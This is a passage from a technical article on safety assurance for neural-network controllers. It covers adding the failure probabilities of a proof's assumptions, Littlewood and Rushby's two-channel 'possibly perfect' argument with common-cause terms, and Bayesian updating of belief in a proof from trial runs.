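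Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and on Mountain Car with a neural-network controller and a camera. They report that it reliably distinguished the original environment from altered ones. The method treats the equations of motion as known and exact, so it measures only uncertainty about perception. It also needs a prior belief, which influences the result more when there are few runs.

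### Adding up the assumptions

Most closed-loop proofs depend on several assumptions, each with its own evidence. The guarantee for a single perception bound extends to all of them, with one more term for the proof itself:

P(run is unsafe) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ + q.

Here each α is the probability that one assumption fails during a run, and q is the probability that the proof is unsound.

Suppose a proof assumes that the disturbances leave their fitted set in at most 1 per cent of runs, that the perception error exceeds its bound in at most 5 per cent, and that the starting conditions or surroundings fall outside the model in at most 0.5 per cent. The engineers also put the chance of an error in the verification tool at 0.1 per cent. These four figures add up to 6.6 per cent.

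They might instead multiply the probabilities that each part holds, which gives 0.99 · 0.95 · 0.995 · 0.999 = 0.935, or a failure probability of 6.5 per cent. Like the product of the monitors' confidences, this calculation assumes independence, and here it can be too optimistic. If the camera fails only in bright sun and the tyres slip only in rain, the two failures never occur in the same run, and the true failure probability can reach the full sum of 6.6 per cent. The sum is valid whether or not the failures are independent, and with probabilities this small it is only slightly higher than the figure from multiplying.

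One failed assumption is enough to invalidate the proof, so multiplying the failure probabilities would be a serious mistake. For the three assumptions, the product is 0.01 · 0.05 · 0.005, or 2.5 in a million, which is the probability that all three fail together if they are independent.

The doubt q differs from the other terms because a tool is either sound for this proof or not. The chance of at least one perception failure grows with the number of runs, but q stays the same. Engineers can't measure q by repeating the run, so they have to judge it from the tool's record and from independent checks of the proof.

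The statistical bounds may add uncertainty. If each of the three bounds holds with 95 per cent confidence, all three hold together with at least 85 per cent confidence.

Trials of the whole system give an independent check on the total, and 44 safe runs are enough for an upper bound of 6.6 per cent. The total is still useful because its terms show where the risk comes from. Perception contributes 5 of the 6.6 percentage points, so a better tyre model would hardly help. If the trials instead produce 15 crashes in 100 runs, at least one term is almost certainly wrong, and engineers can search the recorded runs for the assumption that failed.

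### A component that may be perfect

Multiplying failure probabilities can be correct when a system has a backup. Littlewood and Rushby study systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Their work grew out of the protection system for the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK, in which a computer system with about 100,000 lines of code has a much simpler hard-wired backup.

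Two ordinary channels rarely fail independently, because some situations are difficult for both. Suppose 1 per cent of situations are difficult, and each channel fails in a tenth of those, independently of the other, and never otherwise. Each channel then fails in one situation in 1,000, and both fail together in one in 10,000. That is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

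Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the simple channel, B, is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety. The probability that it is not perfect is p_B, and the share of situations in which channel A fails is p_A. Their argument has three steps.

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does.
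3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact that does not depend on the situation, so it does not affect the chance that A fails this time. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most p_A · p_B.

In practice nobody knows either number, and a doubt about one may be a doubt about both, for example if the engineers misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes:

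P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A · P_B,

where P_A and P_B are now the assessors' own probabilities. With C = 0.00001, P_A = 0.001 and P_B = 0.01, the bound is 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 situations. Half of it comes from C. They suggest that assessors should seldom go below 0.00001 for C, which limits what any backup can achieve on paper.

Another version of the argument uses confidence bounds, following a rule that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 0.0001 and 90 per cent sure of the same bound on p_B, they can be 85 per cent sure that the product is below one in 100 million.

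A neural-network controller with a verified monitor and fallback has a similar structure, with the network as channel A and the monitor and its fallback as channel B. Littlewood and Rushby also analyse monitored systems and recommend simple monitors that engineers can verify or generate formally. In a vehicle, common causes of failure may be significant. If the racing car's monitor and controller both relied on the same LiDAR, a reflecting wall would give both bad data, and the product would be a poor guide to the crash rate.

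A system with a valid proof can still fail, because the specification may be wrong. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks still held plenty. A separate computer monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning system ignored that computer's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. A proof that the warning system followed this rule would have been valid, but it would not have prevented the emergency.

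Trials of such a system also have to include conditions in which the backup is needed. In the highway study, the network alone never crashed in default traffic, so 1,000 safe runs with the monitor in that traffic were no evidence that the monitor worked. The runs with emergency braking did provide evidence, because the network crashed in 99.6 per cent of such runs without the monitor.

### Updating belief in a proof

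The same idea can apply to a system without a backup. Let θ be the probability, judged from the proof before any trials, that the system never fails. If it does fail sometimes, let p be its unknown failure rate. After n safe runs, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next run fails as

(1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

A cautious assessor uses the value of p that makes this largest, which is close to 1/n when θ is high. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure in the trials, and a much lower one would rarely cause a failure in the next run. The table gives the result after 1,000 safe runs.

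| Belief before the trials that the system never fails | Probability that the next run fails, at most |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 3,600 |
| 90% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 270,000 |

Trials alone gave a bound of 0.3 per cent, or 1 in 330, with 95 per cent confidence. The two kinds of figure are not directly comparable, but the table shows how much belief in the proof can add to the evidence from trials.

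It also shows the main objection, which is that the same 1,000 runs lead to results that differ by a factor of 75, depending on a number that somebody chose. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that probabilities of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible for thoroughly verified software, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. Engineers also cannot count runs as trials if they used them to fit the disturbance set, because those runs already contributed to the belief in the proof.

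*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies this kind of reasoning, called conservative Bayesian inference, to neural networks. It takes partial prior knowledge from activities such as formal verification of a network's robustness, then updates it with operational data. However, robustness concerns single executions of a network, and there seems to be no published case of assessors using a closed-loop proof of a neural-network controller as the prior.

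One obstacle is that many of these proofs do not support a claim of perfection. A proof that relies on a 95 per cent perception bound allows for failures in up to 5 per cent of runs. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the two-channel argument to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", and the 2020 framework accepts a prior belief that the failure rate is below some small number instead of zero. Either would suit a neural-network controller better than an assumption of perfection, but a failure rate of 5 per cent is far from small.

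The other obstacle is choosing θ. The racing-car study is one of the few to record how proven controllers behaved on hardware, and its results give little support for a high value. In the unmodified hallway, each of the ten controllers with a proof crashed at least once in ten runs.
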